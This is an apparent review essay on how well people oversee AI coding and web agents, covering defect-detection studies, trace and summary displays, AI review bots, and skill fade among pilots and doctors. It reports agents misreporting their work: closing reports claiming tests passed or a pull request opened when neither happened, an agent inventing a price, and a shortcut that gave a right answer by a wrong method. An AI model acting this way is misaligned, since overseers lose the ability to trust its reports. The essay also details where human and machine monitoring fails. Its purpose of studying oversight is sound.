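Developers differed on whether they needed to read the code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another thought nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That could work for a discount feature, for example, but only if whoever wrote the tests thought to include a customer who returns items.

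Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and interviews cannot measure how many faults these habits let through. In the later *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle an agent's requests for permission, and then surveyed 115 others. About three quarters of the survey's respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and two thirds said they checked its reasoning, logs or trace. However, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of material. One interviewee said that when a delivery is due in three hours, they read nothing, test the result and ship it if it works.

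These respondents seem more involved during runs than the developers interviewed in 2025, since 69% said they interrupted or redirected an agent when necessary. But they may not have watched it closely: 52% of respondents said they checked the result at the end, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Nearly half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and only a fifth said they approved them by default. Yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous command. The two groups differ in many ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that self-reports are unreliable. A third of the respondents did admit becoming less careful about such requests over time.

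### What reviewers find when the faults are known

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured which faults people find in an agent's code. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to produce short programs with a coding agent, such as one that totals members' charges. In each task, the agent's code was correct, contained a silent defect that the automated checks did not catch, or contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem.

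Participants did six tasks in two rounds, working under each condition once per round. They had to get the checks to pass before submitting a task, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how well their solutions had done.

The developers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They noticed four more but did not manage to fix them, so they detected 45% in all. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Their average confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success, so a manager could not have used it to decide which work to check again.

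Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task, which makes it possible to see how the 43 failures came about.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
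| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

In two thirds of the failures, people never tested anything specific to the task. Most of them had done some checking, and might have looked conscientious in a log of their activity, but they had not asked what could be wrong with this particular code. When people saw evidence of the defect, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so another five minutes might not have prevented many of the failures. People who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%). They may have stopped to read and think, although this time could also include waiting for the agent.

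The 39% is an average over six very different defects. Only 1 person in 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one because the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". 9 in 12 resolved one in which the agent ignored refunds when it totalled a member's charges. The brief for that task mentioned refunds, which gave participants something definite to check. The shop agent made a similar mistake with the loyalty discount, but developers may be less likely to catch it because the developer who asked for the discount never mentioned refunds.

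People who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact figures are uncertain, but the overall trend was significant (p = 0.041). Experience with agents showed no such trend, though a modest benefit could have gone undetected with only 36 people. Still, the result agrees with Kessel and Wickens's tracking task, in which people became better at watching a cursor after controlling it, but not after several days of watching it.

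A visible failure may make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Even if we treat every task as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from 29% to 71% for the first figure and from almost 0% to 41% for the second. The two groups also had different mixtures of tasks, although the difference in results remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

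Participants resolved about 40% of all the silent defects, whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. This comparison is also imperfect because the order of conditions repeated in the second round, so by then even participants who met the silent defect first had already seen a visible failure.

Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They became better at recognising the defect but did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. They had also just learned that code they were happy with was wrong, and one said this suggested there might be a trap in the questions. Developers doing ordinary work seldom have a reason to suspect traps.

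### Right answers reached the wrong way

In that experiment, a well-chosen test could expose every defect, but sometimes the output is correct and the fault is in how the agent produced it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine research tasks. (Passi also worked on the 2025 interviews.) In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly and then averages those across the group. The agent instead used data from one fly to represent all of them.

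That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The agent would have passed if the researchers had checked only its answer. They found the shortcut by reviewing how it had reached that answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have given a wrong result.

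A second example involves labels that mark whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air in each video frame. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher first checks whether the graph shows the left and right legs alternating, as they do when a fly walks. This check quickly catches an analysis that has gone badly wrong, but it misses a one-frame shift because the legs still alternate.

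The researchers in this laboratory set the tasks, let the agents run without steering them, and examined the results afterwards. They still found the single-fly shortcut, which gives some support to the view that experts can judge finished work without having been involved in it. But they had designed the task and knew which method they expected. A reviewer who is new to the task has less to compare the trace with. The fieldwork also can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many shortcuts the researchers missed.

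### Doing a task and supervising an agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared people who acted for themselves with people who supervised an agent. They built websites with manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data or an extra item slipped into a shopping basket. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, on eight others. Participants supervised it by watching recordings, and could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

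Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on 4 and less often on 2. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, which seems to count the ties as successes. Some differences were large. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided the consequences of the ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone.

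Much of the apparent advantage of supervising probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so on most tasks a supervisor only had to let it continue. Supervisors also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they had not noticed it.

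People reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised an agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Their comments help explain this small difference. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said they "did not even see other ones". A person with a good agent can thus get better results while paying less attention to the page, but this becomes a problem when the agent makes a mistake without stopping to ask.

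Other experiments compare kinds of supervision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second ruled only on actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. A third set four rules in advance, which allowed an action, blocked it or sent it to them for a decision.

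Salerno and colleagues report that, among the 113 participants, the standing rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either of the other methods. People had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. The automated reviewer sent people all seven excessive actions and three others to decide on, so any that got through in that group did so because a person approved them. This is a problem for the proposal that machines should do the checking and leave the exceptions to people.

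### The missing comparison group

A low detection rate does not by itself show that giving up steering does harm. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 39% of the silent defects, but the study had no comparison group who decided each of the agent's steps. If such a group had resolved 40%, giving up steering would have made almost no difference, whereas a rate of 70% would have meant that it lowered detection by about 30 percentage points.

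The participants had other reasons to miss defects. Some knew little Python, one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, and the passing checks made the code look right. These reasons could equally have affected people who steered the agent. To measure how much stepping back hurts fault-finding, researchers need a comparison group that did the work or steered the agent and then looked for the same faults.

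Comparing developers who already steer with developers who already review would not solve the problem. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. Closely steered work may therefore contain harder faults, and the people who steer it may be more careful.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closer to the comparison we need. Its 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, each had three small programming tasks. They wrote the code for one themselves, used a chatbot for another, and only read the description of the third. The experimenters checked the participants' programs with tests and then planted faults in them, for instance by changing a plus to a minus. For the third task, they planted faults in a program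 the participant had never seen. The participants did not know beforehand that they would have to look for faults.

| Code under review | Planted faults found | Average time taken | Found faults that people put down to remembering the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59% |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 34% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | Not applicable |

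People missed nearly three times as many faults in unfamiliar code as in their own, even though they spent twice as long on it. False alarms also made up about 13% of the places they marked in unfamiliar code, compared with 2% or 3% in their own code and the chatbot's. All three kinds of code differed significantly on a measure that combined time with faults found, though the difference between the participants' own code and the chatbot's was only just significant (p = 0.043).

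This is the best evidence here that producing a piece of work helps people find faults in it later. But the experimenters added the faults after the participants had finished, which favours people who remember the original code. An agent's mistakes are usually there from the start. If the developer who steered the shop agent had also forgotten about refunds, their memory would match the faulty code and would not help them find the mistake. The 22-percentage-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar code may therefore overstate the advantage for faults that were there from the start.

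The experiment also doesn't show which part of the experience helped. Participants spent about 25 minutes writing their own program and 15 minutes on the one they made with the chatbot, so they had more time to get to know their own. They had not tried to solve the problem in the unfamiliar program at all. A developer who hands a task to an agent gives up the writing, the time and the thinking together, so knowing which of these helps matters mainly for restoring the advantage with little effort.

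The participants also used a chatbot rather than an agent. They had to ask for code, judge it and fit it into their program, so they were much more involved than someone reading a trace the next morning. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) did test a coding agent, with 54 computer science students who built a variant of noughts and crosses for the web. Half used an agent that edited the code for them. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

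The students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate programs, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who let edits through automatically, but less than the average for students who wrote their own code. This is weak evidence, because only seven students accepted edits file by file and they started with a better background in web programming. But it fits the earlier suggestion that approving an agent's steps is a poor substitute for deciding them.

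Understanding code is not the same as finding faults in it. The students answered mostly from memory, seeing only the snippets included in a question, whereas a reviewer has the code on the screen. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question that Balepur and colleagues used, but not on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. Answering those questions is arguably the closest of the four tasks to looking for faults, so the experiment gives less reason to worry about reviewers than the overall scores suggest.

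Neither experiment compares someone who steered an agent with someone who only read the trace of the same run. A direct test could pair people, with one deciding the agent's main steps and the other receiving the finished trace. The experimenters would plant the same fault where both could see it and give both the same time to review. They would also have to count the faults that the first person prevented by deciding differently, because those never appear in the trace.

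If reviewers found 39% of the faults and people who had steered the agent found 59%, such a test would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that each person met one fault. That is more than five times as many people as Dissanayake and colleagues tested. Giving each person several faults would reduce the number needed, but the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that it would also make people suspicious, and suspicious reviewers may find faults that they would normally miss.

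## What traces show, what they leave out and whether better displays help

Norman's view that systems hide the evidence people need is easier to test than the effect of no longer steering each step. Researchers can present the same agent run in different ways and count the errors reviewers find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked towards such a test in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

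### Errors people missed in the ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser. Excluding runs that had technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

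The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

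Some people saw a problem but did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. A better display would not have helped that person much. The study also tested only one display, so it shows that people miss errors when using an ordinary trace, but not that the trace causes them to.

### Three ways to summarise a run

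In the second study, participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They used three designs, each with links to highlighted screenshots, and could always open the full trace.

| Design | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% (9 of 23) | 11 of 12 | 7 min 7 s |
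| Citation | A written explanation with links to the evidence | 52% (12 of 23) | 10 of 12 | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 12 of 12 | 9 min 2 s |

The specification did best, but it beat the worst design by only six judgements. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People spent longest with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, and this extra reading may explain part of its lead.

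### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reader to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. To avoid the problem of unequal tasks, the researchers varied which tasks went with which display.

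They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the typical spread of results (the pooled standard deviation), and *J* is a correction slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the spread of about 62 seconds gives −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

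| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because participants rejected fewer correct answers, not because they found more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. This is evidence against the idea that this kind of display makes people better at finding faults.

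A study of twelve people is too small to settle the matter, though. With 24 wrong answers per display, it could easily miss a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time includes the possibility of no effect. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. The time and confidence figures in the table also include only judgements that turned out a particular way, so the figures for the two displays may come from different people and different tasks. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more alike. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

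The ticks may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers placed them by hand, following the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a green tick beside any requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met. A working version would need software to place the ticks, and that software could also make mistakes.

Two other studies tested software-generated displays. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages on which an agent's answer depends, rebuilds them and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people used it on some tasks and an ordinary interface on others, and had to submit their own answers. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 68% of cases with the tool and 61% without it, a difference of 2 cases in 28. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But with the tool, they took 130 seconds instead of 168 on the tasks they got right, and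 their average confidence across all tasks was 6.1 out of 7 instead of 4.8.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time. They got 93% right with a new interface, compared with 80% on an existing dashboard, and were 38% faster with the new one. People can look up these answers in the trace, whereas someone looking for a fault does not know what to look up. Better displays seem to help people find specific information, but there is much less evidence that they help people notice things they did not think to look for.

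### Why a reasonable process persuades

When participants in the design study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Judging the approach this way does catch agents that misunderstand a task completely, but an outline of the steps shows little about how well the agent carried out a sound plan. The shop agent's run looks just like a correct one in outline, so the outline should hardly change a reviewer's opinion about refunds.

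The mere presence of evidence can similarly persuade people. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting screenshots, though they did not always open all of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In the final interface study, many people checked the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. This partial checking probably made their confidence feel justified.

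A complete list of steps includes the faulty one, but a reviewer has to find it among dozens that are fine. A summary is short enough to read, but whoever or whatever writes it has to choose what to leave out. An agent that assumes `total` already accounts for refunds has no reason to mention this in its summary. The specification's list of assumptions is promising because a reviewer of the discount needs to see "order totals are net of refunds". But the list works only if whoever compiles it recognises that statement as an assumption. A change log is similarly limited to the kinds of change its designers defined.

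Both formats also leave out steps the agent didn't take, so a reviewer has to notice that they are missing. In most of the failed recipe runs, the agent had not scrolled down to a section of appetisers whose heading was visible on the page. The shop agent never opened the `refunds` table. Participants asked for displays that would show unsuccessful searches and the options an agent had not taken.

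### How an agent's report compares with its log

In practice, many developers read an agent's closing report rather than its full trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined how well these reports represent the work, using 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. They compared the agent's stated plan and closing report with the log of its tool calls, which the surrounding software records automatically. To make the three comparable, they reduced each to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running a command.

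They measured how far a run departed from its plan as follows:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits, its divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Divergence averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, and agents never carried out 28% of their planned steps. These figures may understate how often agents departed from their plans, because an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would still count as following its plan.

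An agent is often right to depart from its plan, for instance when a file turns out not to exist. Developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code later when it had departed further from its plan, so divergence alone is a poor warning sign. It matters more when reviewers approve a plan and then assume that the agent followed it, one of the shortcuts developers described in interviews.

The closing reports referred to only 9% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so the report had to leave out most actions, many of them probably routine. But the report is a weak basis for reconstructing a run. A language model that tried to infer the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so a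 reviewer cannot tell from an incomplete report that something went wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. In 39% of sessions, the report's sequence of actions matched the plan better than the log. This became more common the further the agent had strayed from its plan (a correlation of 0.55). A reviewer who checks the report against the plan may therefore be reassured in sessions where the agent did something else. Some of this pattern could arise because the researchers classified actions in plans and reports by their wording, but actions in the log by tool and command. If an agent edited a file through a terminal command, its plan and report might count as "writing" and its log as "running a command", even though the report was accurate.

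Some reports were wrong. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although the log contained only text searches of the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have opened a pull request (a proposed code change) that it had never created. It is unclear how common such false claims are. The researchers used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, but it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample, and its errors usually favored the agent. They therefore drew no conclusion from its judgments.

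The shop agent's summary would do well in any such comparison because all three of its claims are true. But it leaves out the false belief at step 3, which the reviewer needs to know about.

### Help from a machine reviewer

A colleague reading the shop agent's trace needs a reason to open the `refunds` table, and another AI system could give them one. Many developers already have this kind of help when they review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot on code they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

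Early results were mixed. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in ChatGPT's code, and reported that people reviewed code better with its help. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), ChatGPT missed more than half of the planted issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarizes that experiment, reports that expert developers who received automated reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Current models are far better at finding bugs, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. But the experiment also found that the automated reviews redirected the experts' attention, and a better model would not necessarily change that.

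In one of the newest comparisons, from November 2026, reviewers found far more errors when they had an agent's detailed work records and an AI system to search them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, gave eight people an hour to review a research paper that an agent had written and in which the researchers had planted errors that contradicted the agent's code or logs. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the records and an "audit agent", which could search them and answer questions. These four found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others.

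It is impossible to say how much of this came from the audit agent, because only the people who had it could see the detailed records. A separate test suggests that the records matter a great deal. When AI auditors looked for false claims in the audited agent's reports, they scored 0.97 out of 1 with the records and 0.27 with the report alone. That result applies only loosely to the human reviewers, because even those without the audit agent had the code. The error count also doesn't separate the errors people spotted themselves from those the audit agent gave them. One reviewer did challenge the audit agent, disputing a supposed numerical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the audit agent withdrew the claim.

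*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Perla, Mohanraj and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a machine's flags, although its reviewers examined AI-generated video advertisements rather than agent traces. They marked scenes in which the product looked wrong, such as one where a suitcase had a wheel in the wrong place. With an AI judge's flags on screen, a majority of reviewers marked 58% of the scenes in 60 advertisements. Two people who reviewed the same advertisements without flags marked 26% on average.

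One of those two reviewers had also reviewed the advertisements with flags two weeks earlier. This reviewer marked 57% of scenes with the flags and 19% without. Without flags, the reviewer's rate fell from 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20, and the median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the rate barely changed, from 61% at the start to 59% at the end. So the flags kept the reviewer's rate steady, but having used them did not make the reviewer better at finding defects alone.

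More marks are an improvement only if they are correct, and nobody had established which scenes were defective. On a separate set of 120 scenes, labelled by people who had not seen the flags, the judge caught about 90% of the defects but also flagged about a third of the good scenes. If it had the same error rates in the main set, where it flagged 70% of scenes, then roughly 65% of those scenes were defective. In that case, the reviewers with flags were about right, and those without missed more than half of the defects. But if the judge raised more false alarms on the newer advertisements, the reviewers with flags may have been accepting its mistakes.

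*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that people follow the machine. People recruited online answered difficult questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model achieved alone. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5, which was not a significant change, where it was wrong. These people were not specialists, but specialists also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted.

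### Restoring judgement or replacing it

A flag helps reviewers judge for themselves again when it replaces a search through the trace with a specific question they can answer. In the shop trace, the flag "The agent never opened the `refunds` table" would do this, because the colleague could look at the table and reject the discount for a reason they understand. In the advertising study, reviewers rejected 153 of the judge's 187 complaints about pronunciation, presumably because anyone can replay a word and listen. They had more trouble with flags about details of a product's shape, which they had to check by comparing the scene closely with photographs.

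If the reviewer cannot check the machine's flags, or stops looking at unflagged work, the machine has replaced their judgement, though total detection may still go up. Suppose a machine flags 80% of faults, and a person working alone would find 45%. Together they find 80% if the person accepts every correct flag and checks nothing else. They find 89% if the person also examines the unflagged work as carefully as before, and the machine's misses are no harder to find than other faults. A company that measures only the total will see a large improvement either way, and may not notice that its reviewers have stopped contributing.

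That contribution is still needed, because machine reviewers miss many faults that are questionable decisions rather than obvious bugs. Sun and colleagues had eight models read records of real coding sessions and identify the decision the user later objected to. Even with their method of organising the evidence, the best score was 0.52 out of 1.

Machines and people may at least miss different things. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check another model's work on 19 compliance tasks. Given more detailed traces, the models rejected more correct work rather than becoming more trusting. They often did so because they could not connect the evidence to the option it was meant to support. The models still caught nearly all the errors, but they were always shown the evidence against a wrong answer. In the shop trace, a human or model reviewer would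 first have to think to look for that evidence.

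## Does the ability to judge fade over months of delegation?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between an hour and a few days, which is too short for skill fade to show up.

Suppose the online shop has delegated its programming to agents for two years, and three of its developers read the discount trace and approve it. Anna built the refund system but has forgotten that refunds have their own table. Ben joined after the shop started using agents and never learned how it stores refunds. Carla knows how it stores them, but after reading hundreds of clean traces, she doesn't stop to think about it.

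Anna's skill has faded, Ben's never formed, and Carla's is intact but unused, though all three cases are easily called deskilling. Carla would probably find the fault if she were told the trace contained one. Anna might need to spend an afternoon relearning the refund code, and Ben would have to learn it from the beginning. A study that only compares how much people find before and after they start delegating can't be used to distinguish faded skill like Anna's from unused skill like Carla's, which limits much of the evidence.

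### Pilots who rarely fly without automation

Airline pilots are a good group to study for fading skills, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, 73% of that time in aircraft with a computer that follows the planned route by itself.

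The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the display that tells pilots how to steer. Yet during arrival and approach, they did not stray from course, altitude or speed significantly more often without these aids than with them. Speed control suffered more in the hectic climb after an abandoned landing.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer. All had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could still tune the equipment to a beacon. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots remembered how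 to work the equipment but failed to keep track of where they were and what had to happen next.

The researchers also had the pilots fly with faulty instruments, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned them. When the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked the cockpit's other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, 15 noticed a problem but only nine diagnosed it. A reviewer who pauses at the `refunds` table but reads on without opening it makes much the same mistake of noticing something and not checking it.

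These results suggest that the skills needed to review work may fade more easily than the skills needed to do it. If programming is similar, a developer could still write code fluently but have trouble following what an agent did. However, Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so the pilots may have done worse at navigating by beacon simply because it is harder than holding a speed.

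Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure the change in a 1971 experiment. They trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying completely, though, while airline pilots still watch the automation do the work every day.

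Pilots might keep the skill by watching the automation closely. To test this, about every two minutes Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and struggled longer with a faulty airspeed reading. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the automation in their daily work and had lost the skill through disuse. But a pilot whose mind wanders in the simulator may make errors there just from inattention, without having lost the skill, which would make the pilot more like Carla than Anna.

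The risk extends beyond the cockpit. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) examined flight planning, a purely mental task, out of concern that systems that manage and present information could erode the skills planning requires.

### Losses that people do not notice

Other evidence is less encouraging about hand-flying skills, and it suggests that people are poor judges of their own decline. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but they flew all five below the standard required for an American airline pilot's certificate.

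An organisation can also overlook the loss. In 2023 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated their work on fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The loss became apparent when the firm stopped using the software and the accountants had to do the work themselves. A case study of one firm shows that this can happen, but not how often. It is also hard to distinguish staff who lost the skill from staff who never had it, because anyone hired after the software arrived may never have learned the work.

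Clinicians may lose some of their judgement even while they are still using an AI tool. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Ehsan and colleagues followed clinicians for a year as they used an AI system to plan treatments. Early gains in efficiency hid a gradual dulling of expert judgement, which the researchers called "intuition rust".

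### Doctors who find polyps with AI

The numbers from colonoscopy are better, because doctors do the same examination with and without AI. They move a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyzes the same images and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from about 28% to about 22%, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review. If doctors were missing that many more adenomas, it would be a serious loss of skill among experienced professionals.

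The study was observational, though, and its measure depends on the patients as well as the doctors. If doctors find adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them, their detection rate will be 28% when 35% of their patients have adenomas, and about 22% when 28% do. The share of patients with adenomas can shift like this when the reasons for examinations change. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports Norwegian data in which doctors found sizeable polyps in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If the Polish doctors tended to use AI on patients they considered likelier to have adenomas, their examinations without AI would have found adenomas less often. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*,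 a 2026 commentary, advises caution about the Polish result.

Pedersen and colleagues also ran a trial to test what happens when doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having previously performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

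| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors ended up about where they had started. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

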